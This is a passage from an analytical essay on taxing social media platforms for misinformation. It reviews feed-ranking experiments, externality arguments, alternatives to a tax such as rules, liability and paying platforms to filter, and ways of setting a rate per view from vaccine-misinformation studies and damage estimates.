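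Observational evidence is consistent with this. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity in two studies, one on the 2020 election and one on the Covid-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett studied the use of each platform as a whole, so the results do not isolate the effect of ranking.

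Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect on opinions, and their design may explain why the Meta experiments didn't detect one. They recruited X users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who finished. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

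| Opinion among people who had used the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Those who switched to the ranked feed also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and inflation. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

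Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and users who left it kept following the accounts they had found there, so the ranking still affected what they read after it was turned off. The Meta experiments only turned ranking off, so they could have found no effect even if years of ranking had changed people's views. The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed respond differently from those who accept the default, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics.

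The X results concern opinions, most of which can't be judged true or false. A person who comes to rank immigration above health care has changed priorities without making a factual error. The same limit applies to a recent experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, in which other researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's ranked feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, which shows that ranking can alter attitudes within a short trial, but it does not measure the harm from false posts.

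### Behaviour

The clearest effects are on what people do on the platforms. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. In the Meta project, removing reshares from Facebook reduced clicks on partisan news.

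These effects benefit the company or change what its users read. Most of the costs that a misinformation tax is meant to cover arise elsewhere, for example when a parent leaves a child unvaccinated. None of the feed experiments described here estimated an effect on vaccination, and the closest they come to measuring such outside costs is voting. During the 2020 campaign, researchers in the Meta project paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance. Deactivation also removes friends' photographs, advertising and everything else on the platform, so even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of ranking.

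### The choice of baseline

The Facebook figures show how much measured amplification depends on the baseline. The table compares Facebook's ordinary ranking with three alternatives, using the rough estimates above and again setting the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100.

| Alternative to the ordinary ranking | Untrustworthy content under the alternative | Under the ordinary ranking | Amount charged to the ordinary ranking |
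|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 100 | 78 | −22 |
| Ranking with the emergency changes | 59 | 78 | +19 |
| No untrustworthy content at all | 0 | 78 | +78 |

A tax on amplification above a chronological feed would charge Facebook nothing, because its algorithm shows people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed does. A strict version of the tax would pay the company a subsidy. Compared with the emergency ranking, the algorithm accounts for about a quarter of the untrustworthy content people see. A tax on every view would charge for all of that content, including the portion the algorithm didn't add.

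The table also compares proportions, whereas harm depends on how many false posts people see in total. Duskin and colleagues describe an experiment at Twitter in which Bandy and Lazovich found that ranking lowered the rate of mildly abusive posts but users still saw more of them overall. Something similar could happen with misinformation, because people get bored with a chronological feed and leave. If Facebook users with a chronological feed saw 30 per cent fewer posts, their total exposure to untrustworthy content would be 70 on the table's scale, and the ordinary ranking would add 8 units instead of removing 22. Ranking adds to total exposure if the fall in posts seen exceeds 22 per cent.

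Switching to a chronological feed usually changes more than the order of posts. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which analyses Twitter feeds from February 2023, the chronological feed showed only posts from accounts the participant followed, while the ranked feed also included posts from strangers. Comparing the two feeds therefore measures the combined effect of recommending strangers' posts and ranking by engagement. A company could stop either practice and keep the other, and a tax might target either one.

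The algorithm also influences chronological feeds. In the same Twitter data, about 4,800 of the 12,200 accounts that appeared in chronological feeds were ones the participant did not follow but saw because someone they followed had retweeted them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises this problem about the Meta experiment, since one person's chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. Gauthier and colleagues found a more lasting effect. After chronological users had spent seven weeks with the ranked feed, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. An auditor who used those feeds as a baseline would treat choices that the algorithm had prompted as the users' own.

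Ranking may also change what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a different feed cannot detect this, because everyone else still posts for the usual ranking. If ranking has encouraged people to produce more falsehoods, those falsehoods appear in both the ranked and the chronological feeds, so the difference between the two feeds does not include them. Clementson's argument is a reason to expect experiments to understate the harm, but it does not establish by how much.

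The difference between algorithmic and chronological feeds may change over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model in which a chronological feed shows people only accounts they have retweeted before, with more active accounts appearing more often. In about a third of the months studied, this feed increased engagement instead of reducing it. A regulator who measured amplification once and applied the result for a year could be wrong, for part of that year, about whether the algorithm raises or lowers engagement.

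For setting a tax, comparing two rankings is more useful than comparing a ranking with no ranking. A company that had to pay for views of false posts would be unlikely to adopt a chronological feed and lose its users' time if it could keep them with a different ranking. It matters more how much exposure the company could avoid by changing its ranking, and how much engagement it would lose. Li and Gao's simulations address both for X, but only in a reconstruction of its software. Bagchi and colleagues' 24 per cent comes from a real platform, but Meta has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes behind it.

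## Why the harm is treated as an externality, and why a price is proposed

If some Facebook employees are right, Meta dropped its emergency ranking measures of 2020 for the sake of growth. Nobody at the company need have wanted falsehoods to spread. Advocates of a misinformation tax think such decisions depend on who bears the costs, and their argument has four premises:

- A platform earns money from the time people spend on false posts.
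- Other people bear part of the cost.
- No market or court makes the platform pay them.
- The platform could show fewer false posts, but only at some expense to itself.

If all four are true, the platform will show more false posts than it would if it had to cover the whole cost.

In *Negative Externalities of Digital Platforms Should Be Taxed* (ICTworks, 2023), Helena Puig Larrauri argues that divisive posts earn a platform little in themselves, because they would have to make up a very large share of all content to move its engagement figures, and they drive away advertisers. Puig Larrauri compares them to factory pollution, which earns the factory nothing but is expensive to prevent. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Khan and Wright, 2021) describes the equivalent expense for a platform, which has to build detection software or employ people to check posts, and loses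 advertising revenue when it limits posts that were spreading fast. A tax only has to exceed what the platform saves by leaving false posts alone, so a low rate may be enough if those savings are small.

The premise that other people are harmed has the least evidence. The experiments with altered feeds did not measure infections or public spending, so advocates rely mainly on cases such as the 2019 measles outbreak.

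Markets sometimes deal with harm to outsiders without any tax. In Technology Policy Institute's *Stan Besen & Phil Verveer on a Coasian Approach to Section 230 Reform* (2022), the economist Stan Besen retells fellow economist Ronald Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's field and eat the crops. If a fence would cost less than the damage, and the two can bargain cheaply, the fence gets built whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for lost crops. A rancher who has to pay builds the fence to avoid the expense. Otherwise, the farmer pays the rancher to build it.

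The victims of misinformation can't easily bargain with a platform because there are too many of them, most lose only a little, and few could say which post harmed them. In *Audited Auctions*, Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) consider letting them bid against advertisers for space in the feed. People with little money would be at a disadvantage, and everyone would face an "inspection paradox": a person has to read a message to find out that it was not worth reading, and cannot get the attention back.

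The same work gives a numerical example of an advertising auction in which outsiders cannot bid. A small firm would pay 1 for a slot, and its ad would bring other people a benefit worth 1. A harmful advertiser would pay 2, and its ad would do damage worth 3. The harmful advertiser wins, which leaves society 1 worse off, whereas the small firm's ad would have left it 2 better off. Ordinary posts compete on predicted engagement instead of money, but their ranking also leaves out the harm to outsiders.

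### Who bears the harm

Van Alstyne (2022), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, separates two ways information does harm. It can lead its reader into a bad decision, or it can harm people outside the conversation. A single post may do both. Suppose a man reads that a vaccine is useless and decides not to have it. If he falls ill, he suffers from his own decision, but he also harms third parties if he infects a colleague or is treated in a public hospital at taxpayers' expense.

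If false stories change enough votes to decide an election, everyone lives under the resulting government, including people who never saw the stories. Kazemi and Mihalcea also include costs to health services, such as unnecessary tests and the time staff spend correcting what patients have read. All these harms depend on somebody acting on a falsehood. As Van Alstyne points out, a person who thinks vaccines don't work but gets vaccinated because the law requires it does no harm. Counting the people who believe a falsehood would therefore overstate its harm to others.

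Some of the harm falls on other users of the platform. When one person argues with a false post, the software may show the post to more people because of the reply. *Noisy Speech Externalities* describes how each additional message, even a sound one, can make it harder for listeners to tell good speech from bad. These users took no part in the exchange that changed their feeds, so the harm to them is an externality. But if the feed becomes unpleasant, they may spend less time on it and the platform may lose advertising revenue. The platform therefore already bears some of this harm, whereas it loses nothing when misinformation means a hospital has to treat more patients.

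Harm to a person who chose to read a post is not an externality in the strict sense, because the reader is a party to the exchange, trading attention for the post. Economists sometimes call harm that people do to themselves an internality. It may still justify government action, such as a ban on selling fake medicine, but the reason is that the buyer was deceived or lacked self-control.

Advocates often blur the distinction between harm to third parties and harm to users. Belgroun and colleagues define externalities as effects on third parties, yet their list includes poor sleep, anxiety and loss of control over one's own attention, which mainly affect the user. Popa-Wyatt also counts harms to users. Including these harms would raise the tax and make it partly a charge for people's own choices. Governments already do this with tobacco, but it needs a defence separate from the externality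 argument.

### The product market trap

One experiment suggests that some of the harm people seem to do to themselves comes from other people's choices. For *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues offered more than 1,000 American college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students first named the payment they would need. The researchers then drew an offer at random and made it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. This gave students a reason to answer honestly.

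The students also valued two other arrangements. In one, other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate. In the other, all participants there would deactivate together.

| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Compared with quitting when others may quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone quitting together | −$24 | −$6 |

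The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. For that user, being without TikTok while others have it is therefore $79 worse than nobody having it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product they would prefer did not exist. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

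*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the full study, concludes that the two platforms benefit these students by the usual measure but harm them when the measure includes the effect on non-users. A government therefore can't infer from heavy use that a platform makes people better off. The exact sums are less certain. In the experiment, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Older users may also feel less pressure to join than students do.

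The trap has little to do with falsehood. A student who stays on TikTok for fear of missing a party would be just as trapped if every post were true, so a tax on false posts would not help. The result better supports a tax on use, or rules about features that make life harder for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues favour such rules, citing TikTok, which hides comments from people without an account, and X, which hides full threads from them.

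### Objections to the externality argument

The objection that a platform gives people what they want doesn't address the harm to third parties, since a drunk driver who wanted the drink can still hurt others. Engagement is also a poor measure of what people want, as Milli and others showed in their audit of Twitter.

However, the objection identifies a gap in the simple calculation. Users pay nothing, so a platform's earnings from a post don't include any enjoyment readers get from it. A tax that ignored this enjoyment could suppress harmless nonsense that people like. Van Alstyne gives the example of a restaurant that told customers to eat there and live forever. The allowance for enjoyment should be much smaller for a falsehood that leads someone to refuse a useful vaccine.

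Engaging posts can also benefit people who never see them, for instance when a reader passes on accurate medical advice. Belgroun and colleagues accept that an exact tax would have to count such benefits as well as harms, and Puig Larrauri notes that many users value personalised recommendations. These benefits are a serious problem for a tax on all attention or engagement, but less so for a tax on false posts alone, which seldom do outsiders much good.

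The experiment with students shows how the benefits of use complicate a tax. TikTok was worth less to its users when others might leave, so each person who stays makes it more valuable to the rest. A tax on use would hurt the remaining users and help people who had never joined. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that some tax must be better than none, because one high enough to end all use would make their sample better off. But a small tax wouldn't necessarily help, since it might reduce the benefits to users before it did much to release anyone from the trap.

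Another objection is that advertisers already punish platforms for bad content. Kazemi and Mihalcea cite a report that Twitter lost half of its top 100 advertisers within a month of Elon Musk's takeover, and some of them publicly mentioned concerns about moderation. The activist group Sleeping Giants persuaded 820 companies to stop advertising with the far-right site Breitbart News. But this pressure depends on publicity. Advertisers on social media mostly choose an audience, not the posts beside their ads, so they can easily ignore what those posts say. They also have reason to care more about embarrassment than about harm, and a false post about measles may do harm without embarrassing anyone. Where advertisers do force a platform to show fewer false posts, the platform would owe less under a tax on views of those posts.

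### Charging the author or the platform

Platforms do not write the false posts, so it may seem fairer to charge the people who do. Under a 2019 proposal by Van Alstyne, as Boston University reported it, an independent body would sample messages, estimate the proportion that were false and damaging, and tax the producers according to the harm. He insisted that this would tax the damage, not the speech. Jay Wexler, a law professor at the university, replied that somebody in government would still have to decide which speech was harmful.

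Van Alstyne also suggested limiting the audience of people who lie. In his 2022 version, a platform would cut a liar's audience from 100,000 followers to 50,000 and delay their messages by a week. Repeated lies would bring harsher limits.

The case for charging authors is that they know most about their own claims. A liar knows that a post is false before any fact-checker has seen it, and can prevent the harm simply by not posting it. Van Alstyne argues that labels and media literacy lessons wrongly leave the work of dealing with falsehoods to people who know less. His argument is weaker for the many people who share a falsehood because they believe it, since they would have to check it like anyone else to find out that it is false.

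To decide who should be responsible for a harm, lawyers and economists often ask who can avoid it most cheaply. Readers are a poor choice because, as Van Alstyne observes, if an advertisement reaches 100,000 people, it is wasteful for each of them to check it when the publisher could do so once. The choice between author and platform is closer. Besen told the Technology Policy Institute that platforms may be the better target because authors are often hard to identify, many could not pay damages, and moderation has economies of scale. Khan and Wright add that only the platforms have full access to the data needed to detect disinformation quickly.

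The platform also controls the ranking, and it can pass a charge on to authors by making them pay or closing their accounts, whereas an anonymous author has no practical way to make the platform contribute. The platform is therefore usually the better party to tax for posts that gain their reach from ranking. Van Alstyne has moved partly in this direction. By 2022 he also wanted to tax platforms in proportion to the harm found in samples of their content, with higher rates for larger and more mature companies.

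Charging authors makes more sense for advertisements, because the platform already has a paying customer to bill. Van Alstyne proposes a voluntary "truth warrant", a sum that an advertiser puts at risk to vouch for a claim. Anyone could challenge the claim for a modest fee, and a random group of citizens would judge it. If they found it false, the challenger would receive the advertiser's money. Otherwise, the advertiser would get it back. The platform would have to carry any ad with a warrant, but would be liable for false ads without one. An honest group with little cash might struggle to put up the money, and people might then mistake the missing warrant for a sign of dishonesty.

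Parker and colleagues, who include Van Alstyne, would instead inspect some ads after they had run and penalise advertisers whose ads did harm. In their example, if the expected penalty equalled the damage, the harmful advertiser would value the slot at 2 − 3 = −1 and would not bid. If the small firm could also expect a reward for the good its ad did, it would value the slot at 1 + 1 = 2 and win the auction.

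Inaccurate inspections can reverse this result. Suppose inspectors check one ad in ten, penalising half of the harmful ads they check and 40 per cent of the beneficial ones. A harmful advertiser that values the slot at 2 has a 5 per cent chance of paying the fine, so it will leave only if the fine exceeds 40. The small firm values the slot at 1 and has a 4 per cent chance, so it will leave once the fine exceeds 25. Any fine between 25 and 40 drives out the beneficial advertiser and keeps the harmful one. A tax on platforms could do similar damage if auditors often mistook honest posts for false ones, since a platform would lose least by dropping honest posts that drew little engagement.

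### A price compared with rules and liability

Economists often prefer a price to a rule because companies differ in how cheaply they can reduce a harm. For example, two platforms might each show two million equally harmful false posts a month, which one can replace for 1 cent each and the other for 4 cents. A rule that made each platform replace a million would cost them $50,000 in total. A tax of 2.5 cents a view would lead the first to replace all two million and the second to replace none, achieving the same reduction at a replacement cost of $20,000. The regulator doesn't need to know either company's costs. But the second platform's users would see as many false posts as before, which could be a serious drawback if those users were the most likely to act on them.

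A tax also raises money, which Belgroun and colleagues would spend on education or treating the harm. Unlike a ban, it leaves users free to keep reading what they like.

Popa-Wyatt argues that bans work when consumption itself is the problem and the government can reliably keep consumers out of the market. Australia has barred children under 16 from social media since December 2025, but an evaluation found that 85 per cent of them were still using restricted platforms three months later. This is good evidence that age limits are hard to enforce, but it is of little use in judging a ban on specific false posts, which platforms rather than children would have to carry out.

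A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Popa-Wyatt objects that a platform can comply with Britain's Online Safety Act, or with the systemic-risk rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, and still profit from harmful amplification up to the legal limit. The large fines allowed under the British law are also a financial incentive, but they give a company that already complies no financial reason to improve further. Under a tax, it would save money on every additional view of false content it prevented.

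Regulators also have to decide how much care is enough. In Khan and Wright's model, people who spread disinformation learn to get around any fixed standard, so the platform can comply with less and less real effort. Khan and Wright prove that no fine based on a fixed standard, however large, will produce the best level of effort. Tightening the standard after each disaster gives the platform a reason to prevent the next one, but this produces the best level of effort only if the regulator overreacts by demanding more than that level.

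A tax on every view of a false post avoids this difficulty in principle, because the bill depends on what people saw, not on how hard the platform tried. But auditors who used a fixed method to identify false posts would face the same evasion.

Governments can also give users more control over their feeds. *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Australian bill that would make platforms repeatedly prompt users to turn off algorithmic ranking. The prompts may help people who regret how they spend their time. They do much less about externalities, because that harm falls on people other than the user who decides whether to switch. Switching may even raise the share of untrustworthy content that people see, as it did in Meta's 2020 experiment.

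Liability would let victims sue platforms, but in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most claims over users' posts. Removing that protection would not be enough for harms that many people share. Besen notes that each victim would leave the expense of a lawsuit to somebody else, and Phil Verveer, a communications lawyer, adds that it would be very hard to prove that vaccine misinformation caused a particular injury. Coase himself thought that direct regulation might work better when a harm affected large numbers of people. Kazemi and Mihalcea would keep Section 230 and use a tax to give platforms a reason to act.

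Lawsuits are better suited than a tax to cases where the liar and the victims can be identified. Kazemi and Mihalcea cite the broadcaster Alex Jones, whom courts ordered to pay $1.49 billion for lies about the families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School. A tax spread over millions of views would not have compensated those families.

Rules work better than a price when a harmful practice is easy to define and has little value, such as hiding comments from people without an account. They are also safer when a little more exposure could do far more damage. For example, if a community's vaccination rate is just high enough to prevent an outbreak, a tax set slightly too low could let through the few posts that push the rate below that level. A firm limit would also be safer for posts inciting a riot, which no government would want to allow even if platforms paid a tax on them.

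### Paying platforms to filter

In Coase's example, a farmer with no right to compensation pays for the fence. In *Social Media and Misleading Information in a Democracy*, Dave, Chremos and Malikopoulos (2020) similarly propose that the government pay on behalf of the public. Because the government negotiates for everyone, the victims don't have to organise.

Each platform chooses how strict its filter is, from 0 to 1, and labels or limits any post whose factual quality falls below that level. A stricter filter reduces the platform's engagement, and its competitors gain some of the users who leave. The government chooses a minimum level of public trust in democratic institutions, averaged across all platforms, and sets aside a budget to achieve it.

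A planner then asks the government and the platforms for proposals and uses them to set the filters and the payments. The payments must balance, and the government never receives money. Platforms as a group may therefore receive money but never pay it overall, although one platform may pay another. Dave and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, companies will join voluntarily and the outcome will be efficient, in that no change could make one participant better off without making another worse off.

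The assumptions are strong. In the basic version, each platform needs at least two competitors, and competitors must be able to monitor how one another's filters affect public trust. The government must also prevent any company that refuses to join from benefiting when others filter more strictly. Dave and colleagues suggest that publicity about the refusal would keep users from moving to that company's platform, but it might attract people who dislike filtering.

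Paying platforms for filters also makes taxpayers fund the clean-up and gives platforms a reason to exaggerate their filtering costs, which is the problem the planner's rules are meant to solve. More worrying, the measure of success includes citizens' trust that political actors are behaving in good faith, so a government would be paying companies to adjust what people read until they trusted politicians more, whether or not the politicians deserved it.

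## Setting the rate per view

If a government charges platforms for showing false posts instead of paying them to filter, it has to choose a rate. The correct rate for a view is its marginal damage, which depends on how much the view changes the viewer's behaviour and what that change costs other people:

rate per view = Δp × c

Δp is the change in the probability that the viewer does something harmful to others, and c is the cost to others if it happens. If a post could do several kinds of harm, the government multiplies Δp by c for each kind and adds the results.

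Suppose a view of a false post about a vaccine lowers the viewer's chance of getting vaccinated by 1 in 100,000, and each missed vaccination costs other people $200. Both figures are invented. The expected harm per view is $200 ÷ 100,000 = $0.002, so the rate should be $2 per thousand views. If the true effect is ten times smaller, the rate should be $0.20, and if it is ten times larger, $20. The rate is equally sensitive to the cost estimate, and errors in the two estimates multiply.

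If a false post earns the platform $5 more per thousand views than the honest post that would replace it, the platform will keep showing it when the tax is $0.20 or $2 per thousand views and drop it when the tax is $20. A tenfold error in the rate can therefore determine whether the tax changes the feed.

### The effect of one view

No experiment could directly measure an effect as small as 1 in 100,000. Suppose a trial showed one false post to half its participants and researchers later checked who got vaccinated. If about half of people would get vaccinated anyway, the trial would need about 39 billion people in each group to detect the effect reliably. Even if the people shown false posts saw 100 each and the effects added up, it would need almost 4 million in each group.

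Most researchers instead ask people whether they intend to get vaccinated. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single exposure to true or false information about Covid-19 vaccines did not significantly change people's willingness to get vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a randomised trial in which five posts of vaccine misinformation slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. The statement concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small.

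An effect that is small in a psychology experiment can imply a very large tax. If five posts together lower vaccination by one percentage point, each post causes one missed vaccination per 500 views. At $200 per missed vaccination, the rate should be $400 per thousand views. A trial that shows one post each to a few thousand people can't distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

Trials that change many views per person are more informative. The 2020 experiment that cut untrustworthy sources from people's feeds removed about 270 views per Facebook user, based on the daily figures in AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). It measured mostly political outcomes. A vaccination trial of the same size would usually miss a change of less than two percentage points, or about 7 in 100,000 per view. It could rule out a tax rate of $400 per thousand views, but not one of $15 or less.

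In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) attribute about 750,000 vaccine refusals to antivaccine tweets, with a plausible range of 572,000 to 926,000. They used records of actual vaccinations in American counties between February and August 2021. They estimated each county's exposure from the number of antivaccine tweets posted elsewhere and how often the county's users retweeted Covid-19 posts from those places. They then fitted an epidemic model in which exposure makes some people unwilling to get vaccinated.

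When Bollenbacher and colleagues shuffled the exposure figures among counties, the relationship disappeared. This is good evidence that the pattern follows Twitter's own network, though counties that retweet each other may also share radio hosts or politicians. The study is still the closest anyone has come to measuring what a tax needs, but it measures exposure in tweets, not views. The researchers could locate about a tenth of all tweets and found 2.2 million antivaccine tweets in that sample, so the full number was perhaps 22 million, or 29 for each refusal. At $200 per refusal, each tweet did about $7 of damage. The rate should therefore be $68 per thousand views if the average tweet had 100 views, or 68 cents per thousand if it had 10,000.

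### Flagged and unflagged vaccine stories

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand counted views in a 2024 study in *Science* of vaccine stories on Facebook. They first showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The more a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, the more it lowered that intention, whether or not the headline was true. Allen and colleagues used this pattern to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

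Researchers compared links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still cast doubt on the vaccine. Many of the unflagged links were accurate reports from mainstream newspapers. The figures below come from *Study*, an article by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

| | Flagged as misinformation | Sceptical but not flagged |
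|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Fall in intention to vaccinate, averaged over 233 million American users | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

Flagged stories did more harm per view, but unflagged stories did 46 times as much harm in total because people saw them far more often. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. Readers of the article learned that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

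A tax on flagged views would therefore have covered only about 2 per cent of the estimated harm. At $2 per thousand views, Facebook would have owed $17,400 for the quarter.

The results also imply a much higher rate. A fall of 0.05 points across 233 million users equals about 117,000 people changing their minds, or 1.3 for every hundred flagged views. Allen and colleagues also estimated that up to 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated without the sceptical stories, which suggests that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. The rate for flagged views should then be about $1,500 per thousand, 750 times the invented rate. This is probably far too high, because survey participants read a headline and answer questions straight away, while Facebook users scroll past headlines and have weeks to hear other views. But even at $1,500 per thousand, the tax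 on flagged stories would have raised only $13 million, against $600 million of harm from the unflagged ones.

The low number of flagged views may partly reflect Facebook's own efforts to limit them. In January 2025 Meta decided to replace its fact-checkers with notes written by users, and AdNews quotes a warning from the team that ran the 2020 experiment that exposure to problematic content could now rise considerably. If it does, flagged falsehoods might do more than 2 per cent of the harm, although someone else would have to flag them for the tax to work.

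Extending the tax to every story that discouraged vaccination would cover misleading stories, but also accurate reporting that readers have good reason to want. The doctor did die, and health officials did investigate. The tax would also apply to reports of real side effects, some of which lead to safer vaccines. Rand suggests that editors ask whether a headline will leave readers with a false impression. That is a sensible standard for an editor, but a tax inspector would struggle to apply it to 13,206 links.

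### The cost to other people

Bollenbacher and colleagues also estimated that the 750,000 refusals led to at least 29,000 cases of Covid-19 and 430 deaths. All of these were among the people who refused the vaccine, so most of this harm is not an externality. They did not count the infections that these people passed on to others, which are the main harm a corrective tax would charge for.

Their figures can still show how a cost of $200 might arise. About 3.9 per cent of unvaccinated people caught the disease during those six months. If each of them infected one other person, and each new infection cost $5,000 in medical care and lost work, a missed vaccination would cost others about $190. But that leaves out deaths. If the people they infected died at the same rate as they did, and the government valued each life at $10 million, the cost would be above $5,000. The rate would then rise from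 $2 to more than $50 per thousand views, even if the post was no more persuasive.

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) derives an optimal tax on low-quality content with two terms. The first is the direct harm to people who consume the content, and the second is the loss of social trust multiplied by a "shadow price", the value to society of a little more trust. The formula is correct given the model's assumptions, but nobody knows the shadow price, and the first term includes harm to readers themselves.

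A formula can also produce a rate above the damage. Solferino (2026), in *Platform-Driven Hate Speech*, models a government that taxes a platform on how strongly its algorithm amplifies hate speech. More amplification creates more people who spread hatred and more victims, and the government counts the cost of both. It also counts the tax revenue as a benefit, but not the platform's lost profit as a cost. If collecting the tax costs society nothing, Solferino's condition for the best rate rearranges to

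τ = D′ + γ / |γ′|

D′ is the harm done by one more unit of amplification, γ is the amount of amplification, and |γ′| is how much amplification falls when the tax rises by a dollar. If D′ is $2, γ is 4 and |γ′| is 1, the rate is $6. A corrective tax would be $2, so the other $4 serves only to raise money.

### Estimates of the global damage

The damage per view is very hard to measure directly. It could instead be calculated by dividing an estimate of the total damage by the number of views, but Kazemi and Mihalcea write that there are no good public estimates of what misinformation costs. They do cite a figure of $78 billion a year as evidence that the harm is large enough to justify a tax. The figure comes from CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2019), which the cybersecurity company commissioned from Roberto Cavazos, an economist at the University of Baltimore.

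| Part | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market losses | $39 billion | 0.05% of the value of the world's stock markets |
| Financial misinformation, US | $17 billion | Bad advice to retirement savers |
| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | Forecast size of the social media management and analytics market in 2022 |
| Public health, US | $9 billion | Yearly cost of vaccine-preventable disease in adults |
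| Platform safety | $3 billion | Apparently Facebook's safety budget |
| Political spending | $0.4 billion | 2% of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $0.25 billion | Apparently the advertising revenue of extremist and disinformation sites |

The parts add up to slightly more than $79 billion. Half of that is the stock market figure, and Cavazos's main example is an incorrect ABC News report from December 2017 about Donald Trump's former national security adviser. American shares lost $341 billion in value in half an hour and recovered most of it by the end of the day. A broadcaster made the mistake, not a social media platform, and people who sold at the low price lost roughly what the buyers gained. The $17 billion comes from Economic Policy Institute research on financial advisers with conflicts of interest, whose clients would have received the same bad advice without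 Facebook.

Other parts are not damage to outsiders. Platforms already pay for their own safety teams, and what campaigns spend on spreading falsehoods does not measure the harm those falsehoods do. The public health figure is the most relevant, but using all of it assumes that misinformation caused every case of preventable disease in American adults.

A better total would still not give a usable rate. Nobody knows how many views to divide it by, and the result would be the average damage per view, whereas a corrective tax should be based on the damage from one more view. Suppose the first million views of a rumour persuade 100 people to skip a vaccine, and the next million, which reach mostly the same people, persuade only 10 more. If each skipped vaccine does $200 of damage, the average is $11 per thousand views, but the second million do only $2 per thousand. If the platform is deciding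 whether to show that second million, a tax at the average rate would be more than five times too high.

A newer and larger estimate has similar problems. *The global economic impact of disinformation*, by the French technology consultancy Sopra Steria (2026), puts the worldwide impact in 2024 at $417 billion, with a range of $356 billion to $516 billion. More than half of the central estimate, $227 billion, is consumer spending influenced by fake online reviews. A shopper who pays $30 for a kettle because of a fake review has not lost $30, since they still have a kettle that probably works, and most such reviews appear on shopping sites rather than social media. Only $9.8 billion of the central estimate is for harm to vaccination, mental health and the like.

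Parker and colleagues did use a price per view in their simulations of advertising auctions. They combined a published estimate that spam costs $1.53 per thousand views with readers' ratings of notes on misleading X posts. The $1.53 measures the cost to the people who see the spam, so its closeness to the invented $2 is a coincidence. To allow for harm to the rest of society, they tried a scale of harm about 3.6 times as large, and the estimated gain from one form of penalty rose from $20 to $430 per advertisement. They call their results illustrative and expect the true scale to vary substantially between types of content.

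### Choosing a target instead

Kazemi and Mihalcea propose picking a reduction target and adjusting the rate until platforms meet it, which avoids the need to estimate the damage. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates set out this approach for pollution in 1971.

Suppose false posts get 10 billion views a year across all platforms, and the government wants to cut that to 7 billion. It charges platforms $1 per thousand views, and the total falls to 9 billion. It then keeps raising the rate until the total reaches 7 billion, at $3 per thousand. Each platform has then removed every view that it could replace for less than $3 per thousand.

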